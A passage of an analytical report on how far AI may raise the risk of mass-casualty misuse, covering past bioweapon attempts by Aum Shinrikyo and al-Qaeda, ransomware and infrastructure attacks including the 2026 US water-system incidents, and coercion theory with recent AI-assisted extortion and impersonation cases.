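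The first half of the argument is convincing. Knowing that Aum had biologists tells us little if they had the wrong specialty. But the conclusion goes too far, partly because of another case from the same source. Al-Qaeda hoped that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to a biological programme. The microbiologist it found, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he was short of money, staff and time, and he wasn't prepared to do any laboratory work himself. Two groups with very different beliefs thus ran into similar trouble, which suggests that hostile groups are prone to it and that it wasn't peculiar to Aum. If so, their past failures are some evidence of how the next group would fare.

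The tiny number of cases limits what can be concluded from them. Aum, al-Qaeda and Islamic State were the three best-resourced groups to try, and none of them produced a weapon that could kill on the scale they wanted. If each had a 30% chance of doing so, to take an illustrative figure, all three would still have failed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The three failures therefore rule out near-certain success for a well-resourced group, but they are too few to distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% one.

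Bergen agrees with the sceptics that the barriers to these weapons were too high for terrorist groups in the years after September 11. He thinks officials at the time exaggerated what terrorists could do, with disastrous results in Iraq. Unlike the sceptics, he now expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers. He cites an August 2026 announcement by Stanford scientists that AI had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people, and a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model listed thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. He also repeats the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's caution that a list of compounds is a long way from a working product.

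All of this evidence is about what professionals can do with AI tools. Bergen's evidence about terrorists, if anything, points the other way, since he shows them failing with these weapons and then killing many more people with guns and vehicles. He also says the present alarm feels more believable than the last one because it comes from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians. Their warnings are weak evidence about hostile groups, because these executives know their models well but have no special knowledge of how cults and insurgents behave, and they have products to sell.

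Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, used the same anniversary to argue nearly the reverse. He says that frightening stories about technology distracted the United States from the growing terrorist threat of the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, add that governments, including Russia in Ukraine, are using chemical weapons now, while imagined AI attacks get the headlines and the US government cuts the staff who understand the subject. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't answer Bergen, because a country can neglect a present danger and still be right about a future one. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on planners' tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

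### Which of Aum's failures AI advice could affect

Of these groups' failures, AI could most plausibly reduce the lack of expertise. A model with reasonable knowledge of several sciences would have given Aum a breadth that Endo lacked, and its answers might have shown the cult's leaders that he was unsuited to the job. Aum could also have consulted it without letting another person into the secret, although a company that hosts a model may notice what its users are asking.

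Advice would have helped less with the practical work. Danzig said that the cult's biologists lacked a "hands-on feel" for it, a kind of tacit knowledge. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary, Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI doesn't remove this barrier because new tools require new expertise. That judgement was reasonable in January 2024, but models have improved so much since then that it needs to be tested again, and the historical record can't be used to test it.

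AI seems unlikely to fix dishonest reporting inside a group. A model can assess progress only from what people tell it, and members who misled their guru would have had the same reasons to give a model false information. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who already believes in his own destiny could become even more confident in a bad plan after a long conversation with one.

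A group's impatience and hierarchy are even harder to change from outside. Asahara already had people around him who could have told him that a project wasn't ready, but he was unwilling to wait. An AI adviser would not have made him more patient, because he could easily have overruled it. AI also would not have removed the group's fear of the police, and saved conversations might even have given investigators evidence.

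The argument is different for a group organised unlike Aum. Three people working as equals would have less of the rivalry, flattery and hierarchy that trouble large organisations. If AI let them cover the knowledge that Aum spread across many people, they would avoid some of the cult's failures by staying small. But they would also lack Aum's money, premises and labour. None of these cases involved such a small group, so they can't show whether better advice would outweigh those disadvantages.

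### Why so few people have tried

Amesh Adalja, an infectious-disease physician, used to give talks on how feasible a biological attack was. He writes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that someone in the audience almost always asked why, if an attack was feasible, no large one had happened, and that he seldom had an answer that satisfied him. The number of trained people makes the absence of such an attack more puzzling. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

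Attackers tend to choose other weapons partly because they usually want something, and disease is a poor way of getting it. Like CSIS, the specialists Olvera interviewed think attackers have good reason to prefer familiar weapons. Olvera adds that AI makes familiar weapons easier to use too, so their advantage over disease may stay about the same. Bergen's figures fit this view. The man who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, but he killed 49 people with guns, roughly ten times as many as Ivins, a leading specialist, killed with anthrax.

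Lack of education doesn't explain why such attacks are rare. Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Bergen concludes from this that terrorists will be able to use the new tools. The finding also means that technically educated terrorists have existed for decades and have mostly chosen bombs.

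How much we can infer about motive from the rarity of attacks depends on how many people could have carried one out, and experts disagree enormously about that number. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans had the means to misuse the genetic material of viruses. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, applied stricter conditions and estimated 40 to 70.

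If Ivins was the culprit, Olvera's count is one fatal attack by an able person in forty years. That is one attack for every 400,000 person-years if there were 10,000 able people, or one for every 2,000 if there were 50. If AI gave the same ability to 100,000 more people with the same inclinations, the first rate would imply one attack every four years and the second would imply fifty a year. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because a single event is almost no basis for a rate and Ivins didn't use a virus. The people AI would add might also be less stable than scientists with careers to protect, as Amodei fears.

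The gap between the two results matters more than either result. If thousands of people could have attacked and only one did, hardly anyone wants to, and spreading the ability would be less alarming. If only a few dozen could have, the lack of attacks is very weak evidence of what everyone else would do. The more that difficulty explains the lack of attacks, the less we can infer from it about motive. This weakens the case of sceptics who argue both that attacks with these weapons are extraordinarily difficult and that the lack of them proves how few people want such weapons.

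The record of attempts may also be incomplete. Police learned the extent of Aum's biological attempts only after the subway attack, and officials in Oregon took a year to recognise the attack there, after a quarrel inside the commune. If other attempts failed without being detected, more people have tried than the record shows, and the average attempt is less likely to succeed than the recorded cases suggest.

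Few of the people known to have tried these weapons wanted to kill on the largest scale. The Rajneeshees wanted votes, and Nakam wanted revenge on a particular enemy. Aum did dream of the apocalypse, but it carried out its deadliest attacks to get out of legal trouble. A lone attacker may lose patience after failing, but Aum kept trying. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult, and Danzig was struck by how often it returned to biological weapons after years of mistakes.

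## Ransomware and sabotage of critical systems

Cyberattacks happen every day, so there is far more evidence about them than about attempts to use poison or disease. Most attackers lock or steal data, usually for money. A few disrupt physical equipment by interfering with operational technology, the computers that control machinery such as pumps and turbines. Attacks on data can also stop physical work. A hospital that can't read its blood tests may have to cancel operations even though its equipment still works, and a company may switch off working equipment because it no longer trusts its office computers.

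### Six attacks from before 2026

| Attack | What stopped | Time to recover | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | No reliable total |
| Kyiv power grid, December 2016 | Electricity in part of the city | About an hour | No reliable total |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | The country's largest fuel pipeline | Five days to restart, longer for normal supply | $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered |
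| JBS, meat processor, May 2021 | Plants in North America and Australia | About four days | $11 million ransom |
| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | Medical payments and prescriptions | Weeks for most services, nine months for the last | About $3.1 billion in 2024 |
| Synnovis, London, June 2024 | Blood tests for several hospitals | Several months | About £33 million |

Only the attackers in Ukraine interfered with physical equipment directly. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both power cuts. After the first one, engineers drove to substations and restored power by hand, and the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. Dragos, an industrial security company, later argued that the 2016 attackers, who cut power in Kyiv for an hour, had been trying to cause physical damage that would last much longer.

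The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline reached its business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack might spread. The pipeline normally carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers rushed to fill their tanks until more than ten thousand petrol stations had run out of fuel. Much of the harm therefore came from the precautionary shutdown and panic buying. JBS, which processes roughly a fifth of American beef, was also attacked, but by its own account it lost less than one day's worth of production.

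The two attacks on health care lasted much longer. Change Healthcare handled about 15 billion transactions a year between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting treatment approved. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people. In London, hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 procedures, and the health service appealed for donors of type O blood because laboratories could no longer match patients' blood quickly. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death.

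The attacks on physical equipment were over within hours, while the attacks on data disrupted care for months. People can close a switch or open a valve by hand, but they can't process thousands of blood samples or millions of insurance claims a day on paper. Six well-known cases can't establish a rule, and an attack that destroyed large equipment that takes a year to replace would cause a longer disruption than the attacks on data did.

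Deaths from ransomware are hard to count because the patients were already ill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, compared what happened to patients in American hospitals before and during attacks. It estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That total is close to California's threshold for a single incident, but it comes from many separate attacks. Change Healthcare's costs were three times the billion-dollar threshold, though a court might not count lost business and recovery costs as property damage.

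### The poisoning that may never have happened

In February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people, saw the cursor on his screen move by itself and raise the setting for a treatment chemical to a dangerous level. He immediately reversed the change, and nobody was harmed. Three days later the county sheriff told reporters that an intruder had tried to poison the water, and the incident became a standard example of what hackers could do to a city.

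In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the reported hack of the city's water plant a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI said it had investigated but couldn't confirm a targeted intrusion. In 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois had similarly reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a water pump, but federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The connection from Russia came from a contractor who had logged in while on holiday there.

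In both cases officials had seen something real and guessed at the cause. Attackers' claims are no more reliable. KTVZ's *US officials find weak security practices at water plants* describes how Russian-speaking hackers broke into several American water plants and posted videos that exaggerated the results. The plants returned to normal operations. For any new incident, it makes sense to ask separately what happened to the equipment, who did it and whether they used AI, because good evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

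### What officials confirmed in 2026

| Event or warning | Confirmed physical effects | Who was responsible | Published evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US water systems, July | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Iran suspected, no official US finding by late August | None in the official July notices |
| US advisory on industrial controllers, 19 August | None | Nobody named | Agencies state that attackers used AI-generated code |
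| UK cyber agency's account, 24 November | None described | Nobody named | Agency reports attacks by AI agents, without figures |
| FBI warning, 5 December | None described | Nobody named | FBI cites victims' reports and its own investigations |

The July attacks disrupted people's lives the most. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how a pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it relied on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow by hand within a couple of hours. Another Minnesota town, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Clayton County, near Atlanta, told people to boil their water and restored service within hours, after tests showed that the supply was safe. In New Jersey, staff at two utilities switched to manual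 operation and customers noticed nothing.

The main official record is a 30 July notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and some had lost pressure or had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes, which explains the advice to boil water. On the same day, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported that some utilities had been running their plants by hand for a sustained period. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) adds that drinking water in the affected regions had remained safe.

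The published totals measure different things. SecurityWeek's *Water Sector Cyberattacks Reportedly Hit at Least 12 States* attributes the figure of 12 states to ABC News, and the FBI had confirmed seven when it issued its notice. CISA later counted more than 100 systems that attackers targeted in July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) cautions that this isn't a count of successful break-ins or of separate utilities. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

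Suspicion fell on Iran because the United States was at war with it and hackers linked to Iran had attacked American water systems before. In 2023 one such group took over machines at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made them display anti-Israel messages. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the July attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group calling itself APT Iran claimed credit for the Minnesota attacks and also claimed to have access to power grids. But state officials weren't sure that a single attacker was responsible for all of the attacks, and eSecurity Planet found that the US government had not publicly blamed anyone by 27 August. By October, a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), was calling them attacks "by Iranian hackers" without qualification. That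 may well be correct, but the claim that a hacker was behind the Oldsmar incident came to be accepted as fact in much the same way.

AI could have helped the July attackers, but the official notices contain no evidence that it did, and none from July mentions AI. On 19 August, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, CISA and other agencies published an advisory about people who were using AI-generated code against industrial controllers in the United States. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects this advisory to the July water attacks by noting that this type of device played a key role in them. The connection is loose, because the August advisory concerned a different manufacturer's equipment from the July notice.

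The evidence of AI use in the August advisory is much stronger, but nobody has confirmed any physical damage. NSA (2026) lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possibilities. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring systems to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. An April advisory had blamed Iranian-affiliated actors for related attacks, but the agencies named nobody this time, as TechInformed points out.

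In the advisory, the agencies' most important claim about uplift is that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against industrial systems. Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of such systems, told Greig that people who couldn't previously have written these tools can now produce them. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to buy the devices or study the manuals first. Ouagrham-Gormley found this kind of expertise hard to pass on in weapons programmes, but for industrial systems much of it is in documents that a model can read. However, Proctor and Mueller both sell protection against these attacks, and the agencies haven't published a comparison of what the same people could do with and without AI.

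A British case that summer sounded more serious. Sabin relays a *Telegraph* report that Iranian-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The shutdown didn't affect the country's wider power supply. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the American incidents, but noted that nobody had disclosed the type of plant or which devices the hackers had reached. With so little public information, the case is weak evidence about AI or the danger to the grid.

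### The autumn warnings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents built on software designed to test defences. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

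The NCSC said these tools gave attackers "an uplift in capability" but nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Both can be true if the uplift is mostly in speed, cost and persistence. An attacker who can quickly try a great many targets doesn't need a new technique. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, similarly forecasts that attackers will become faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

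The agency published no figures with its claim, so the size of the rise is harder to judge. Three weeks earlier, officials were warning that AI had greatly increased the number of software flaws people were finding, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching increase in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements could be true, because AI-assisted attacks might rise from a low level while the total changes little. Some of the increase could also come from investigators learning to recognise AI agents. The agency is more worried about the future, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

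The newest warning is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not machines cleverer than people. A Trump administration executive order tells agencies to use the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI reported that since at least October, attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. AI had automated several stages of these break-ins, from the first search for an entry point to the theft of data.

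Skinner notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits and described no physical effects. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Officials attributed most of the widespread technology failures that disrupted American services in the weeks before the warning to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

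### How bad could an attack on infrastructure be?

Long power cuts kill people. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut off about 50 million people, most of them for less than two days, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 deaths in New York City. After the winter storm of February 2021, which left millions of Texans without electricity, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. No attacker caused either disaster, but they show that an outage lasting days can pass the legal threshold of 50 casualties, whereas the attacks on Ukraine's grid cut power for six hours at most. Much of the argument about catastrophe therefore depends on whether an attacker could keep essential services off for long enough.

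Attackers have already passed the financial threshold. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malicious software in Ukraine that spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, far more than any of the six attacks above cost. The software destroyed data rather than machinery. It did so much harm partly because companies in many countries had connected their networks to each other.

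Engineers call this kind of spread a cascading failure. When one system fails, others that depend on it fail in turn, and the total harm can be far greater than that of the original fault. Without electricity, for example, water pumps and mobile phone masts stop once their backup power runs out, and repair crews then struggle to communicate. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security, argue that AI could add new dependencies between systems. If many operators rely on the same model, a fault in it could mislead all of them at once, even if their equipment is not physically connected. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how often this would happen or how many people it would hurt.

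Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky write in CyberScoop that a broad attack on American water systems could have consequences comparable to a nationwide public health crisis. They point out that about 45,000 of the country's systems each serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that many of these lack the money and staff to protect themselves. But their small size also limits the harm, because an attacker would have to disable a great many of them to affect most of the population. The July attacks, on more than 100 targets, led to no confirmed widespread contamination. Water operators including Chris Hughes, one of only two in Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin that it might be difficult to poison a supply from a distance, although Hughes could imagine other kinds of damage.

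The known attacks on equipment ended quickly mainly because staff could switch to manual operation. This worked in Ukraine, Minnesota and New Jersey, and the FBI and EPA urge utilities to keep practising it. It requires people who know how to run the plant without its computers, and every utility that replaces staff with automation loses some of them.

It also works less well if many places need help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten specialist crews are available and each needs half a day to restore one plant. They could restore 30 plants in a day and a half, but 3,000 would take them 150 days. Most plants have their own operators, who would start work immediately, but attacks that are individually minor could still become dangerous if AI allowed a group to run thousands at the same time. Lee's remark about the number of simultaneous victims in July is worrying for this reason,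 whether or not AI was involved.

To cause a catastrophe, then, an attacker would probably have to disable many systems at once, keep them down for days, and do it when people were vulnerable, such as during a Texas winter. States have come closest to this. McLaughlin describes how Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China, has hidden inside American infrastructure for years, possibly to cause disruption during a war over Taiwan. Such an operation requires patience and money, and AI seems likely to reduce the need for labour more than the need for patience.

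### Why terrorists are missing from the record

No destructive cyberattack has been confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation. The closest case was in April 2015, when hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and covered its web pages with Islamic State propaganda. French investigators later suspected Russian hackers, and Western governments now blame Russian military intelligence.

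The observation depends on what counts as terrorism. The United States has listed Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation since 2019, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the group behind the Aliquippa attack as backed by the Guard. If investigators tied the July attacks to the Guard, those attacks would in a sense be the missing case under American law. But the Guard has a state's money and engineers because it is part of one, so we would learn little about what a cult or an insurgent group could do.

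Two explanations are plausible. Terrorists may have lacked the skill, in which case the drop in required expertise that the August advisory describes is very worrying. Or they may have seen the results of such attacks and decided that bombs work better. A two-hour water shortage frightens people much less than a massacre does, and even the Russian state, with years of experience, cut power in Kyiv for only an hour. The second explanation fits the preference for familiar weapons that CSIS describes, and if it is correct, AI would make less difference.

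Most people with the skill to sabotage critical systems have reasons to hold back. Ransomware gangs need victims who are alive and able to pay, and after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the gang responsible said it wanted money, not trouble for society. States have to consider retaliation. A group that wanted mass death and had nothing to lose would have neither reason for restraint. This applies Amodei's argument about ability and restraint to computers, where it is stronger than in biology because attackers lose little when an attempt fails. However, such a group would still have to turn a break-in into days of harm while engineers worked to undo it, and no one is publicly known to have done that on a large scale yet.

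## Coercion through hostages, extortion and pressure on officials

A group that can cause harm may get what it wants just by threatening to. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of such threats to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by Thomas Schelling, the economist Bergen quotes. Schelling was mostly concerned with nuclear strategy, but he also used kidnappers and blackmailers as examples.

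Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* separates coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the victim decides, while coercion leaves the decision to the victim and tries to make refusing more painful than giving in. The victim has to believe that refusing will bring harm and that giving in will prevent it, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to cooperate.

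### Why coercion is harder than destruction

A simple inequality captures both beliefs. Let H be the threatened harm and C the cost of giving in. Let p be the chance, in the victim's eyes, of suffering the harm after refusing, and q the chance of suffering it even after giving in. A victim who weighs only these costs will give in if

C < (p − q) × H

If thieves threaten to publish a hospital's records, publication might cost the hospital $10 million. If the hospital thinks the chance of publication is 80% if it refuses to pay and 30% if it pays, paying reduces its expected loss by $5 million, so it gains by paying any amount less than that. If it thinks the chance is 80% either way, it has no reason to pay. Threatening greater harm wouldn't help the thieves, because paying still wouldn't make that harm less likely.

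Schelling thought that coercion was hardest when the victim has to do something, which he called "compellence", rather than refrain from something, which is deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, he explains that a deterrent threat can be left in place indefinitely, while someone who wants to compel must set a deadline, make clear how much is enough, and often start the harm before anyone believes the threat. The victim also needs some assurance that one concession won't lead to another demand, which Schelling says ordinary blackmailers find difficult to provide. A saboteur doesn't have to meet any of these requirements. Schelling also describes a film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where some money is hidden. The captive stays silent because both men know that killing him would make it impossible to learn the location from him.

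Coercion also requires that the two sides' interests aren't completely opposed. A group that wants as many deaths as possible has nothing to offer in return for a concession, so an apocalyptic cult would be bad at blackmail. But many groups have mixed motives. Islamic State ransomed some of its hostages and killed others to attract recruits.

Schelling called hostages "the power to hurt in its purest form". Stolen data and disabled public services serve the same purpose, since each gives the attacker something to damage or give back. They differ in how well the victim can check whether the attacker has kept a promise.

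| What the attacker controls | Can the victim confirm the threat? | Can the victim confirm that giving in worked? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostage | Partly, because criminals can fake evidence | Yes, when the person comes home |
| Stolen data | Often, if the thief shows a sample | No, because the thief may keep a copy |
| A disabled service | Yes, because it has stopped | Yes, when it works again, though the attacker may return |

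### Whether concessions encourage kidnapping

A government might protect its citizens by always refusing kidnappers' demands, if giving in teaches kidnappers that kidnapping works. The United States adopted this policy almost by accident. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's killer. When a reporter asked about the demand, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official.

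Brian Jenkins covers this history and the evidence since in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). He began studying hostage-taking at RAND in 1972 and later helped companies and families with negotiations, including some that ended with a ransom. He found little evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers and somewhat better evidence that paying encourages them. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government refused to bargain, so guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

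*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the strongest statistical case for refusing concessions. It uses a model that looks for dates when the underlying rate of kidnapping changed, and compares groups of countries that differed in how often they conceded. It estimates that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

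Two other studies that Jenkins reviews found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took. One, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, concluded that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was within reach. The other, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which Bergen co-wrote, found that Americans were about a fifth of the Western hostages taken but 41 of the 90 murdered since 2001. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*.

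The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a group that collects a ransom has more money and more reason to kidnap again, but may then seize whichever foreigners it can find. In that case, paying would endanger foreigners of every nationality, and refusing to pay would do little to protect a country's own citizens. The data can't settle this because there are few cases (Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans in 47 years, about eight a year) and governments hide some of their deals. The high death rate among American hostages may also partly reflect jihadists' hatred of the United States. Jenkins is more confident that kidnappings decline when the authorities catch the kidnappers and break up their organisations.

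### Costa Rica's refusal to pay

In April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang reportedly based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies. The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reports a ransom demand of $10 million, while *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports $20 million. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado Quesada, refused to pay and said the attackers wanted to destabilise the country during a change of government. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office.

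On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and allegedly demanded $5 million. The two waves of attacks targeted 27 institutions in all. Tax and customs systems stopped, teachers missed their pay, and health workers couldn't open medical records. Council of Europe slides also list delays to surgery, appointments and laboratory results. The disruption lasted until the end of June.

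Costa Rica's foreign trade chamber put the losses from the first 48 hours at $125 million, at least six times the ransom. The figure is rough, because the chamber represents businesses that were losing money and published its estimate within days. If it is even roughly right, the government refused a demand much smaller than the damage. But governments also have to consider that paying may invite another gang to attack and makes a new president look weak. The attackers were able to do the country great harm but, as far as the public record shows, got no money from its government. The attack took place before capable chatbots existed.

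### What AI has added so far

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes the clearest public case of extortion with AI. A criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions, and then threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands from $75,000 to $500,000, but Anthropic wrote that some exceeded $500,000. The AI helped with the break-ins and analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand.

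Schelling wrote that a coercer needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". Learning this used to require reading through a victim's files, which is slow work that AI does well. Anthropic believes the operation would otherwise have required a team. That is plausible, but the company published no comparison with what the same criminal could have done without AI. It also described him as sophisticated, so the case isn't evidence about novices. Anthropic didn't report whether anyone paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations, so outsiders can't judge how persuasive the real ones were. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophe.

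In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, and that many of the people they contacted were current or former officials. The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to 2023 and added White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress to the list of people impersonated. The impersonators asked for money, personal documents or introductions to other people, and sometimes discussed trade and security policy. This is deception more than coercion, since the targets think they are helping someone they trust. The FBI did not say how many victims there were or describe any official who changed a public decision as a result.

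Faked kidnappings fit Schelling's theory more closely, because a threat works if the victim believes it, even without a hostage. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who alter photographs from social media and send them to families as proof that they are holding a relative. The warning doesn't count cases or mention AI, although AI tools can alter photographs. The evidence is better for faked voices. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that the FBI's total for AI-related losses includes losses from calls that used cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress.

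The newest annual totals are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public.

| Type of complaint in 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million |
| Any crime labelled AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million |

The AI label overlaps with the other rows and covers about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. It depends on victims noticing or suspecting that a criminal used AI, so the true share could be quite different. The figure for ransomware losses is certainly too low, because it normally leaves out lost business and some victims report no amount. Most extortion is small-scale, with an average reported loss of about $1,400. The FBI also received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to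 publish intimate pictures.

Complaints about government impersonation rose from 14,200 in 2023 to 17,300 in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026). Cheap voice cloning may have contributed, but the totals cover every kind of government impersonation scam, including many run from ordinary call centres.

None of these FBI and Anthropic documents describes a group using AI to hold people hostage or to control an official's decisions. The evidence of AI-assisted coercion consists mainly of one extortion campaign described in detail, some warnings without case counts, and crime totals that combine very different offences. Successful blackmail of an official could also stay secret for years, because both the official and the blackmailer would have reason to hide it.

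AI seems least useful for the physical part of hostage-taking. Al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate held the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis for 22 months, during which people had to guard, feed and hide him. Its advice on bargaining might matter more. Jenkins judged that Antonio Savasta, who led the Venice branch of Italy's Red Brigades, knew how to plan a kidnapping but had no idea how to negotiate an end to one. Savasta's group murdered the executive Giuseppe Taliercio after holding him for 47 days. A competent adviser might have helped Savasta get a ransom, which would have been better for Taliercio but worse for the group's next victim.

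### What limits this kind of leverage

Verification defeats a fake threat completely, but it does nothing against an attacker who really has the hostage or the data. A family that reaches the supposed hostage by phone has nothing left to fear from the caller. The FBI advises people to agree on a code word in advance and to try to contact the relative before considering payment. An official can likewise call a colleague back on a number already known to be genuine. If most ransom messages are fake, families will think each one less likely to be real, and a kidnapper with a real hostage will have to work harder to convince them. The danger is that a family may wrongly dismiss a real demand and lose someone.

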